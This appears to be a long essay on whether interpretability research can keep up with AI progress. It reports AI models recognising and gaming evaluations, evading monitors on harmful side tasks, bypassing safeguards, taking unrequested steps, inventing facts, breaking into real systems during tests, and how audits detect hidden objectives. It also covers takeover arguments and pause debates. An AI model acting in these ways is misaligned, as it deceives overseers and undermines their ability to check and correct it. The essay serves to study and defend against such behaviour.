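Even if neurons were readable, superposition would still create misleading connections between unrelated features. According to Turner and colleagues, even a perfect set of features would have to pass information through the narrow residual stream, where these connections arise. Anthropic had earlier noticed that many connections between features in Claude 3.5 Haiku went unused across millions of tokens.

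This problem could get worse with size. Doubling a model's width and its number of layers gives it four times as many neurons but a residual stream only twice as wide, so twice as many neurons share each dimension of the stream. Whether this increases interference depends on how many neurons are active at once, and nobody in this debate has measured interference across a range of large models.

In Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, Goodfire's chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, describes the layers of neurons as fairly tractable but predicts that researchers will need other tools for the residual stream and attention heads.

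### Counting neurons as models grow

The Goodfire sparsity figures come from one model, so they cannot show what happens with scale. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), an independent study, tested 23 open-weight models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. It measured how many neurons each model had to keep on each token to stop its loss from rising by more than Goodfire's figure of 2.9%.

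Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number it needed still rose about twentyfold. The number rose in the other three families too:

| Family | Sizes compared | Growth in parameters | Neurons needed per token | Growth in neurons needed |
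|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 100× | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 23× | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 7× | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 4× | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× |

In every family, the number of neurons needed grew more slowly than the number of parameters. If the growth in Gemma 3 was steady, each tenfold increase in parameters multiplied the neurons needed by about 4.5. Following one prediction therefore takes more work in a larger model, but the work grows more slowly than the model does.

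Part of the increase may come from setting the budget as a percentage of loss. Larger models start with a lower loss, so a 2.9% limit is stricter for them. It allows a rise of 0.087 from a loss of 3.0, but only 0.058 from a loss of 2.0. The count also measures how many neurons matter, not how easy each one is to interpret, so a model that needs 286,000 clear neurons could be easier to study than one that needs 14,000 unclear ones. inneratom-ai plans to test Cammarata's 90% by labelling neurons, which would address this second issue directly.

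The group also found that Goodfire's headline figure makes its model look sparser than it is. The model has a shared expert that runs on every token, in addition to the experts that the router chooses, and Goodfire kept all of the shared expert's neurons. Keeping 7.8% of the neurons in the chosen experts therefore means keeping about 18% of all active neurons. When inneratom-ai ranked all the active neurons together, the model needed 12% of them.

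The router may also make the neurons look more selective than they are. In two other mixture-of-experts models, neurons looked unusually selective only on the tokens that the router sent them. They looked almost as selective when the group sorted the same tokens with a standard clustering method, so the sorting accounted for much of their apparent selectivity. The group has not yet run this check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on which token comes in.

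### Naming, explaining and predicting

Cammarata's essay got an enthusiastic reception, but several specialists objected. *Media Monitor (2026)*, summarising an MIT Technology Review article of 19 October, reports that Jacob Hilton of ARC estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models. Hilton thought the essay gave the public an unrealistic picture of the field. Potts called the essay little more than a hunch and said it did not make the underlying problems any easier. Nanda found it interesting but did not think it significantly changed the big picture.

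All three responded before the November studies, which supply measurements that answer part of Potts's first complaint but not the rest of the criticism. Cammarata agreed that some readers had taken his claims too far and that his findings were not a full solution. He said it was still an open question how much combinations of neurons matter.

Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% differ so much because "understanding a model" can mean several things. In the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, researchers name a part when they find a neuron or feature that stands for Texas. They explain the computation when they show that the model combines "Texas" and "capital" to produce "Austin", how it does so, and that it doesn't reach the answer another way. They predict behaviour when they can say how the model will respond to questions nobody has asked it, or how often it will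 be wrong. Most of the new evidence is about naming parts, although the tests of descriptions also involve predicting what single neurons do.

Mostly accurate names for neurons may still produce poor explanations, because errors add up. Suppose a model reaches an answer through a chain of 50 neurons, and researchers have a 97% chance of reading each one correctly. If the errors are independent, their chance of reading the whole chain correctly is 0.97⁵⁰, or about 22%. To raise that to 95%, they would need to read each neuron correctly 99.9% of the time.

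Real errors may not be independent. If most of them concern one kind of neuron, many chains will contain no errors. Some computations also involve many neurons that do similar work in parallel, as Shone and Dunlap found for facts, and a mistake about one of them may hardly matter. But longer computations leave more room for error, whatever the size of the model. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes Google DeepMind's team as saying that most existing techniques struggle with behaviours that involve complex environments and long chains of thought as well as large models.

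ARC's AlgZoo shows that it can be hard to go from naming a model's parts to predicting its behavior, even when the model is small. AlgZoo is a collection of models with fewer than 1,500 parameters each, many of which nobody has explained. ARC could say roughly what some of the neurons do in one of them, the 432-parameter model, but failed to understand it fully. The largest Gemma 3 model has over 60 million times as many parameters as that one.

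Hilton's 0.01% figure may even be too high by ARC's strict standard of explanation, but someone who only wants to know roughly what a neuron is for can already learn a great deal about a model with billions of parameters. AlgZoo's models do arithmetic-like tasks with very few neurons, so each neuron may have to do several things at once. Cammarata's results with image models suggest that a larger network could use separate neurons for these things, so a small model can be harder to interpret neuron by neuron than a large one.

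Researchers may be able to predict a model's failures without interpreting its individual neurons. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) describes a plan to track the structure that a model acquires during training and use it to calculate how often the model would fail catastrophically, even if no one has seen it fail. ARC has not yet built the estimators this requires. If it succeeds, the compute needed for the calculation would matter more than how many neurons a person can understand.

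*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) praises Goodfire's work but asks which texts its results came from. Descriptions that hold for ordinary text might fail for the unusual inputs that worry safety researchers most. It proposes testing them on jailbreaks, gibberish, strange tokens that make models misbehave, and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt. Such a test should also show that a description of the internals predicts more than someone could work out from the prompt alone. Goodfire's 95%, measured against random text, doesn't show this, since a neuron about Colorado will mostly fire in passages that are plainly about Colorado.

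Meanwhile, the most capable models are becoming harder to understand from what they write. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words, and that OpenAI found the chain of thought of GPT-6 Astra less informative to monitors than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. The models compared differ in capability, and may differ in training as much as in size. Still, a person who relies on written reasoning can understand a more capable model less well even if its neurons are easier to label.

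## Does looking inside find what testing misses?

A clearly labelled neuron makes a model safer only if somebody uses it to find a problem that simpler methods would have missed. The most direct way to check whether interpretability does this is to plant a problem in a model and see who can find it.

### A hidden objective

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues gave a language model a secret aim in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), the trial that Amodei cites in support of brain scans for AI. The aim was to do whatever is rated highly by reward models, which automatically score answers during reinforcement learning. They first trained the model on made-up documents describing 52 quirks of reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. Then they trained it to exploit most of these quirks, and it went on to exploit others that it had only read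 about. They also trained it not to reveal its aim. A user might have noticed chocolate in a recipe where it didn't belong, but would have had trouble guessing why it was there.

Four teams who knew nothing of this investigated the model:

| Teams | Could talk to the model | Had its weights | Had its training data | Found the aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three teams | Yes | Yes | Yes | All three |
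| One team | Yes | No | No | No |

The successful teams used sparse autoencoders, hostile prompts and searches of the training data. Their success may not be due to internal tools, because they had both the model's weights and its training data, while the fourth team had neither. The training data included the made-up documents, so a team could learn about the quirks by searching it, without examining any activations. Separating the two effects would have required one team with only the data and another with only the weights. The sample is also tiny. If access made no difference and exactly one team was going to fail, there was a one in four chance that it would be the team without access.

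Searching the training data could work less well when a commercial model picks up a bad aim by accident, because the data probably won't contain documents that spell the aim out. Tools that examine the model's internals might also do worse, since an aim that researchers trained in deliberately may be easier to find than one that emerged gradually.

Google DeepMind counts the extraction of a hidden goal among the successes of sparse autoencoders. It considers them a powerful tool for discovering things nobody thought to look for, but says that researchers who already know what they want to detect do better to collect examples of it.

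### Sparse autoencoders against simpler probes

That advice comes partly from an experiment that Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported in March 2025, some months before their team announced its change of direction. To find out whether sparse autoencoders could help with a practical task, they tried to detect harmful requests to a chatbot, including some disguised with a jailbreak. They expected a probe that used only a few meaningful features to work better on unfamiliar prompts than one that used all the activations, which could more easily learn accidental patterns.

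They trained the probes on 4,046 prompts, using activations from a middle layer of Gemma 2, an open-weight Google model with 9 billion parameters. Some harmful prompts included jailbreaks, such as an instruction to play a character. Some harmless prompts looked harmful, such as those that contained a dangerous request but asked only how many words it had. The researchers then tested the probes on 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with jailbreaks and ways of making harmless prompts look harmful that were not in the training data.

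| Probe | Familiar kinds of prompt | Unfamiliar kinds |
|---|---|---|
| All activations | Nearly perfect | Nearly perfect |
| One autoencoder feature | Could not fit even the training set | Much worse |
| About 20 autoencoder features | Good | Distinctly worse |

Training the autoencoders further on chatbot conversations closed only about half the gap. Smith and colleagues also trained an ordinary probe on the autoencoder's reconstructions of the activations. This probe did significantly worse on unfamiliar prompts than one trained on the original activations, which suggests that the autoencoder had lost some of the information needed for the task.

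The autoencoders did help in one way, by revealing that the harmful and harmless training prompts differed in formatting, for instance in whether they ended with a bracket. A probe could therefore have scored well by detecting brackets. The researchers removed these differences before running the comparison. They acknowledge that this may have helped the ordinary probe more than the autoencoders, but think they could have found the problem another way. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) also tested autoencoders for spotting accidental patterns and poor data, and got similar results from simple methods without them.

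Both kinds of probe read a model's internals, so the experiment counts against one internal tool and in favour of a simpler one. Companies now use the simpler kind. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, a probe on the model's activations screens all traffic for hacking-related content and passes what it flags to a separate language model, which helps decide whether to block the conversation.

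This is a practical success, but the probe's advantage is that it costs less, not that it detects something missing from the text. Anthropic could have the separate model read every message if it were willing to pay.

### From 0% to 8%

The strongest evidence that an internal method can find what tests miss comes from Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025. According to Google DeepMind, the model's rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests had unexpectedly dropped to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them.

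Lindsey's team at Anthropic then ran the tests while subtracting a steering vector for evaluation awareness from the model's activations. The rate rose from 0% to about 8%. The best vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts. Sparse autoencoders did no better, though researchers had put a lot of effort into using them to find cleaner directions. The team's understanding of the model was very incomplete, but it was enough to show that the score of 0% was misleading.

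To interpret the 8%, though, researchers have to rule out that the steering itself caused the bad behaviour. Google DeepMind calls this a core difficulty of such work. Subtracting a vector pushes activations away from their usual values, which may impair the model and could lead it to do harmful things it would never do otherwise. Researchers can check for this by testing whether the steered model still does ordinary tasks well. They can also push the activations equally far in random directions. If random pushes raised the rate to 5%, at most the remaining three percentage points could be due to the loss of evaluation awareness.

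The prompts could cause a subtler side effect, because a vector built from one pair contains every difference between the two, not just the idea of a test. If the prompt about a test also had a more moral tone, subtracting the vector might weaken the model's ethical tendencies. Researchers would then wrongly conclude that the model behaved worse because it no longer recognized a test. If evaluation awareness is responsible, vectors built from differently worded pairs should give similar results.

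The steering also only partly removed the awareness, so the rate for a completely unsuspecting model could be higher than 8%. Alignment tests deliberately put models in tempting situations, so the 8% doesn't measure how often the model misbehaves in ordinary conversations.

An easier solution would be to make the tests more realistic. Google DeepMind says that better data often solves such problems, but it doubts that anyone can keep making tests so realistic that improving models can't tell them from real use. Later models have continued to recognise tests. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 was often aware of being evaluated but didn't always say so.

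Throwing out the tests that a model recognised and relying on the rest may leave testers with the least evidence about the situations that matter most. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that Claude Mythos Preview privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts from Anthropic's main set of behavioural tests. The share was especially high in scenarios about resisting shutdown or working with great autonomy.

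### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

MRI scans, to which Amodei compares good interpretability, have produced false findings. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. In a standard analysis, activity in parts of the salmon's brain appeared to predict the emotional content of the pictures.

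The researchers did this to expose a statistical mistake. They compared the pictures with activity at many points in the brain without correcting for the number of comparisons. If a thousand points have nothing to do with the pictures, about 50 of them will still pass the usual 5% threshold by chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on AI models has the same problem. Saliency maps, probes, sparse autoencoders and even methods for finding circuits can all produce plausible explanations of networks with random parameters, which have no learned mechanism to explain.

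In one demonstration, researchers gave the language model BERT random parameters and had it process 300 sentences from film reviews. They searched its activations for directions that correlated with whether a review was favourable, and many were statistically significant at the 5% level. Correcting for the number of comparisons would probably remove these findings. But a simple probe also distinguished favourable reviews from unfavourable ones better than chance, and that correction doesn't solve this problem.

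A probe can detect a review's sentiment from a random network's activations because the network scrambles its input without erasing it. A sentence containing "dreadful" still produces different activations from one containing "superb", and the probe can learn the difference. The probe's success shows that the activations contain information about the sentence, but not that the network has computed the reviewer's opinion.

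*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* therefore recommends also running every method on a randomised copy of the network. Suppose a probe is right 85% of the time on the trained model and 70% on the random copy. The probe beats guessing by 35 percentage points on the trained model, but only 15 of those points depend on anything the model learned. When the researchers applied such a test to probing, it eliminated some false discoveries and made many of the remaining effects much smaller. Researchers can also compare a model with a half-trained version of itself, or randomise just one block of layers to test whether a finding depends on it.

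Even with these comparisons, several incompatible explanations may fit a trained network equally well. If two pathways can each produce an answer, a researcher who isolates one will find it sufficient and may take it for the explanation. Another researcher could do the same with the other pathway. Exhaustive studies of toy networks have found many such rival explanations of the same behaviour. More targeted interventions, such as blocking each pathway separately and then both together, can help distinguish these explanations.

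The probe for harmful requests can still be useful. Its users need it to sort new prompts correctly, which they can measure directly, whether or not the model itself has a concept of harmful intent. The warning matters much more when researchers use a tool to say what a model was thinking, because they usually have no independent record of its thoughts to check against. The Sonnet 4.5 result falls between these cases. The researchers showed that the vector changed the model's behaviour, which a probe alone cannot show, but their explanation of why depends on ruling out the side effects.

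### Problems that people found from behaviour

Potts cites GPT-4o's excessive flattery as a problem that people could find and fix without studying the model's internals. He says that they worked out its root causes through informal analysis, and that he would have been convinced of the link between interpretability and safety if internal methods had played a meaningful part. He calls flattery "safety-adjacent", not necessarily a safety problem.

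The episode also does not show that testing before release was good enough. OpenAI released the update in April 2025 after good results in its standard tests, although some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. Users noticed the flattery within days, and OpenAI withdrew the update. Catching the problem after release worked because flattery is easy to see and OpenAI could undo the change.

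Anthropic also relied on transcripts to find more serious incidents in 2026. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real companies' systems during hacking tests. The test instructions said Claude was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet.

Anthropic found three of the cases by having AI agents search about 141,000 transcripts. That search left out some transcripts from tests that also had internet access, and Anthropic found the fourth case when it assembled those transcripts for METR. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million (about 2%) with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The wider search found the same four cases and no others as serious.

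So the fourth case was visible in the text, but the first search was incomplete and missed it. A probe applied to the same 141,000 transcripts would have missed it too. Internal methods are more likely to help when even a complete record of a model's words and actions leaves out something important.

### Less to read

Developers expect this to become more common, because newer models such as Claude Mythos 5.2 put less of their thinking into words. OpenAI has measured a similar decline, reporting a "substantial decrease" in how well monitors can judge GPT-6 Astra's behaviour from its chain of thought (quoted in The Stack, *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*). Astra did significantly worse than GPT-5.6 Sol at most output lengths, so the difference isn't simply due to one model writing less.

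OpenAI's safety overview of Astra concludes that models of this class could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions. This conclusion rests largely on tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring, so it mainly concerns what Astra can do rather than what it tends to do. OpenAI saw no sign that Astra hides messages inside ordinary-looking reasoning, and it thinks the risk may be limited mostly to tasks that require little reasoning. Astra was less likely than Sol to break safety and security restrictions overall. Its users may therefore have a better-behaved model that is harder to check. OpenAI says the results show the need for ways to audit models in addition to reading their chains of thought.

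Anthropic has tried to measure the same contest between models and monitors. One of its tests, LinuxArena, gives a model a computer task together with a harmful side task, and measures how often it completes the side task without the monitor noticing. Anthropic gives these figures for its best attempts to get each model to evade detection:

| Model | Model behind the monitor | Success without written reasoning | Success with written reasoning |
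|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview (April 2026) | Opus 4.6 | 15% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) | Opus 4.8 | 22% | 13.9% |

Anthropic improved the monitor between April and September, which roughly offset the newer model's greater skill when the model reasoned in writing. Without written reasoning, the newer model succeeded more often despite the better monitor. These results also come from attempts the models were instructed to make. Anthropic says its monitoring of real use found no overtly malicious actions or long-term strategic deception by Mythos 5.1. It did find that the model got around a safeguard to finish a user's task in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs.

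The decline gives developers more reason to want monitors that read activations, but it could also make such monitors harder to develop, because researchers will have fewer written thoughts to check them against.

### What release decisions rest on

Safety reports show how far companies already rely on internal evidence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, sets out eight claims to support its assessment of the risk that a misaligned model causes a catastrophe:

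1. The models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities.
2. The expected harm from known misalignment is low.
3. Severe misalignment that nobody has detected and that affects a model's behaviour in general is very unlikely.
4. The expected harm from undetected misalignment that appears only in certain situations is low.
5. Safeguards are likely to prevent a catastrophe from known misalignment or from the kind that appears only in certain situations.
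6. Safeguards are somewhat likely to prevent one from undetected misalignment of the general kind.
7. Anthropic has considered enough of the ways in which things could go wrong.
8. The risk that somebody deliberately makes a model misaligned is low.

None of these claims is about a mechanism inside a model. Internal evidence matters most for the third, which depends on what Anthropic might have failed to notice. Anthropic supports that claim with its experience of earlier models and of deliberately training models to be bad, an examination of how it trained the current models, and its alignment assessment. Only the alignment assessment is an obvious place for evidence from activations, and it consists largely of behavioural evidence.

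For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic had AI investigators run about 4,100 investigations of the model's behaviour, most with many conversations. It also reviewed transcripts from training and from use by its own staff. The system card presents the study of the model's internals as a check on whether these methods are reliable, since a sufficiently clever model might fool them.

For the check, an investigator based on Claude reviewed transcripts with the help of a natural language autoencoder, the tool that describes activations in words. It looked for places where the descriptions differed from what the model had written or done. Claude grouped the findings, and people reviewed the groups. Among other things, the investigator found cases in which:

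- the model complied with a harmful request while apparently believing that it was in a fake environment built to test whether it would refuse
- the model debated at length whether to do something harmful, although the tool suggested that it had already decided
- the model took a serious step that the user had not requested, while apparently representing the user as having approved it
- the model invented something and apparently knew that it had done so

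These descriptions could change how people interpret the behaviour. A long debate in a transcript looks like careful reasoning, but it looks like a pretence if the model had already reached a decision. A model that mistakes an unauthorised action for an authorised one needs different training from one that recognises it lacks permission. Anthropic did not consider any of the patterns a sign of significant misalignment.

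The exercise provides less evidence about whether examining a model's internals reveals entirely new problems. Behavioural monitoring had already flagged the transcripts as concerning, and most came from an early version of the model, so the investigator mainly looked for new explanations of known behaviour. In one example, the tool described a long, simulated emotional support conversation as a graded evaluation, although neither the prompts nor the model's replies mentioned graders.

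To judge that example, a reader would need to know how often the tool describes a conversation as a test when the model does not suspect one. If the model rarely suspects a test, even a fairly accurate tool could produce more false reports than correct ones, and readers would not notice if researchers published only the most striking examples.

Internal evidence has nevertheless become a more regular part of Anthropic's reports. In February 2026, Anthropic described its interpretability work on Claude Opus 4.6 as "exploratory" and listed it after several other arguments that the model couldn't have undermined its assessment. By April, Anthropic was monitoring activations at scale during Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning. In June, it used interpretability to conclude that Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless actions while aware that they were transgressive. The reports on Mythos 5.1 and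 5.2 also included white-box analyses.

Behaviour still influences the final judgement more than internal evidence does. In April 2026, Anthropic rated the overall risk from misalignment as very low, though higher than for earlier models. In August it raised the rating to low because of uncertainty after the incidents in hacking tests, although it says it thought its arguments probably still supported the lower rating. Three weeks after the Mythos 5.1 card, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 kept the rating at low and cited the August report. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agreed with that rating for the November model.

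How Anthropic adjusts its arguments for a new model supports the same conclusion. It judged the evidence from its alignment assessment to be somewhat weaker for Mythos 5.1 than for Mythos 5, because its staff had used the newer model less. Removing the study of internals from the report would take away some protection against a model that fools the company's tests, but most of the argument would remain.

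Outsiders have had little chance to check how reliable the internal evidence is. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report when writing *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, so they could assess the report's reasoning but not repeat its studies of activations. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review but did neither. METR expects different terms in future.

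### What would count as an advantage

Researchers could settle part of the question by repeating the hidden-objective trial with better comparisons. All teams would get the same time, computing power, transcripts and training data, but only half would get the weights. Auditors without the weights should be able to use the strongest low-effort methods, including AI agents that question the model and search its data. Otherwise, internal tools could look better only because they were compared with weak alternatives.

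The trial would also need many more teams. Suppose ten teams have the weights and ten don't, and eight of the first group succeed compared with four of the second. If the weights didn't help, chance alone would still put the first group at least this far ahead about 8% of the time, given 12 successes in total. With 20 teams in each group and the same success rates, that probability falls to about 1%. Using AI agents as the auditors would make this many repetitions affordable.

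Some of the models given to auditors should have nothing wrong with them, and the auditors shouldn't know which ones. This tests whether a tool finds sinister aims in harmless models. Other models should acquire their faults as a side effect of ordinary training, because methods that find planted faults may miss natural ones.

No company can plant every fault that a future model might develop, so results from real releases would be even more convincing. Before a release, researchers could record how often they expect the model to misbehave in particular situations, then compare this with what monitors find afterwards. Suppose ordinary tests of a coding agent suggest that it bypasses a permission check in 0.1% of difficult tasks, while tests with evaluation awareness suppressed suggest 2%. If monitors later find a rate of 1.8% in similar tasks, suppressing evaluation awareness produced a much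 better forecast. This method would also have to beat tests rebuilt from real users' transcripts, which don't require access to activations. One close match could be luck, but Anthropic released at least four new models between June and November 2026, and a company releasing models at that pace could make a dozen comparisons within two years.

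## Can understanding catch up in time?

Developers may not have time for two years of comparisons. In April 2025, Amodei expected interpretability to become a reliable "MRI for AI" between 2030 and 2035. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predict in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They roughly mean AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. If both forecasts are right, such systems will exist for three to eight years before anyone can reliably diagnose their faults.

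### Where the 2027 forecast comes from

The main evidence is METR's October 2026 assessment of Anthropic. METR estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would not have surprised it. It guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. They then used several methods to estimate when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive:

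| Method | Predicted date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's "research taste" in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing benefit to researchers from each point on a capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Extend workers' own reports of how much AI helps them | Mid-2028 |
| Run the group's full model, keeping only runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

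Several of these methods rely on data from Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The group also published quickly and warned that its modelling might contain errors. Its forecasts have changed a lot within a year. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) had moved Kokotajlo's date for fully automated coding, a lesser milestone, from late 2029 to mid-2028. Less than three months before the November update, the chance of a speed-up of 1.7 by November was under 4% even in the group's most aggressive model. The forecasters could not settle on why their model had been wrong.

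In a comment added to *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024) after METR's report, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist offers another explanation for Anthropic's acceleration. OpenAI's progress on a combined index of capabilities roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Nobody credited coding agents for the first jump, because they weren't good enough yet. Reinforcement learning could therefore have caused both jumps, with the benefit reaching Anthropic later. If so, the second jump might not lead to further acceleration, and 2027 would be less likely.

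In Cotra and Narayanan's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Arvind Narayanan gives a more general reason to expect slower progress. Developers of systems such as self-driving cars have to learn from failures in real conditions, which takes time, and people may not want to be the test subjects. This limit should affect AI research less than driving, since companies can run many research experiments on their own computers.

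### Two times faster or seven

OpenAI's published losses have also been falling faster. Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to the figures and found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, which is 7.1 times as fast. If a model typically gave the right token a probability of 40%, a year of progress would raise that to about 41% at the old rate and about 47% at the new one.

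That doesn't mean models are gaining abilities seven times as fast. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in between came from later stages of training, which this measure leaves out. The slow early line therefore understates how fast models were improving and makes the later change look larger. He also reports the researcher Toby Ord's suggestion that the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but does not rule it out, because OpenAI used only a small amount of text.

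The timing may also reflect one company's problems. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then applied two years of accumulated research at once in a model from about March 2026. If so, the steep line shows a company catching up and should flatten. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports a milder acceleration on a broader measure. The best score on Epoch's capabilities index grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two, but the article dates the change to April 2024, which is too early to confirm or refute a break in 2026.

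Even a twofold acceleration would make it less likely that understanding will catch up, unless interpretability is accelerating too. Nobody can plot that comparison, because interpretability has no measure that researchers have tracked for years, as they have tracked loss.

### Anthropic's 2027 goal

Amodei announced in 2025 that Anthropic aims for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027, which is the nearest thing to a public deadline. He did not define "reliably" or "most", or name a test that would show whether the company had succeeded.

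A claim that interpretability tools can detect most of a model's problems is hard to check, because it requires knowing how many problems the model has, including those nobody has found. Auditors could plant 40 faults and count how many the tools detect. If the tools found 30, the detection rate would be 75%, but that rate would apply only to the kinds of fault the auditors thought to plant.

Outsiders can see that Anthropic uses the tools more in its safety reports. Those reports describe individual findings, but calculating a detection rate would also require a count of the problems the tools missed. Some of the work in Lindsey's December update may not help with safety until mid-2028, 18 months later. Anthropic could still meet the goal, depending on what it counts, but the public evidence doesn't show how close it is.

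### The case for stopping

Some people think that nobody should keep scaling while the outcome is so uncertain. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has studied the risks of advanced AI since the 2000s, make the best-known argument for this in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Their reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. Engineers grow modern AI and do not craft it. They understand the training process but not the mind it produces.
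2. Training selects for behaviour that scores well. It doesn't let engineers choose what the system will end up wanting, and the result will probably differ from what they intended.
3. A superintelligence that wanted something else would have no reason to preserve humanity, and people would be unable to stop it.
4. Developers normally learn from failures, but nobody would survive this one to learn from it. The methods have to work the first time a system is powerful enough to win.

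They conclude that governments should ban further AI development worldwide and be prepared to use force to uphold the ban. They suggest making it illegal to own more than eight of the most advanced chips of 2024 without international monitoring. They would also ban publishing research on more efficient AI methods, since these could make dangerous systems possible on fewer chips.

Interpretability would not be enough to change their minds. Yudkowsky argued in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that even if one company could see what was going on inside a dangerous model and refused to run it, another company would build one a couple of years later. A scan can show a developer that something is wrong without showing how to fix it, and it cannot stop developers who ignore the result.

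Amodei accepts the first step and uses the same image of growth as Yudkowsky and Soares. He disagrees with them about the fourth, particularly about whether lessons from today's models will carry over to much stronger ones. Nobody can test that on systems that don't exist, but researchers can compare successive generations of models. Ordinary tests have become less informative as models have learned to recognise them, and the chain of thought of OpenAI's newest models reveals less to the company's monitors. Both changes support Yudkowsky and Soares. On the other side, Cammarata found no sign that neurons become unreadable as models grow, and GPT-6 Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than its predecessor. None of this comes close to establishing that the first superintelligence would kill everyone, a conclusion that also depends on the second and third steps.

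The forecasters at the AI Futures Project want to stop for more tactical reasons. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) argues for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious. He would then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China were determined to race regardless, he would resume development, but only as fast as necessary to stay ahead. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress.

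### The case for slowing down

A larger group wants to keep the option of slowing down. In the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), employees of leading AI companies warn that automated AI research could accelerate progress "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for pacing that progress. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, counted 1,134 signers when the statement appeared on 28 July, and the total later reached 1,171.

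The signers do not ask for a slowdown now. They say that companies and countries are under too much competitive pressure to slow down alone, and that the means to slow down together do not yet exist. This modest request drew signatures from people with quite different views, including Amodei, Kaplan, Olah, Pachocki and Leo Gao, who defends complete reverse-engineering. In a personal comment, Gao compared the point at which AI starts to build better AI to a runaway nuclear chain reaction, and wrote that going slower would provide "much-needed time".

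Amodei (2026) went further in September. *We Must Pace the Frontier* gives two reasons for slowing the growth of capabilities. One is that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation. The other is the Hugging Face incident. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months, a similar group of agents could take over the whole internet with a network of hijacked computers.

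He also thinks earlier calls for a pause made little sense, because models in 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive people in significant ways, and researchers would have had little use for the extra time. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026, models had become "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into what can go wrong, and he believes that an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the risk.

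This point is fair for research on deception but weaker for interpretability in general. Researchers found induction heads in models with two layers, and Gao and his colleagues explained how their small model closes a string. People could have used a pause in 2023 to develop such methods, even if they couldn't yet study a scheming model.

Amodei proposes that outside evaluators work inside companies with employee-like access, that companies in democracies coordinate with government support, and that democracies then seek agreements with authoritarian governments. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) adds an outline for US legislation in November, including risk assessments, independent testing and limits on using AI to improve AI. Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build it first, its benefits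 are large, and he believes companies can build it safely.

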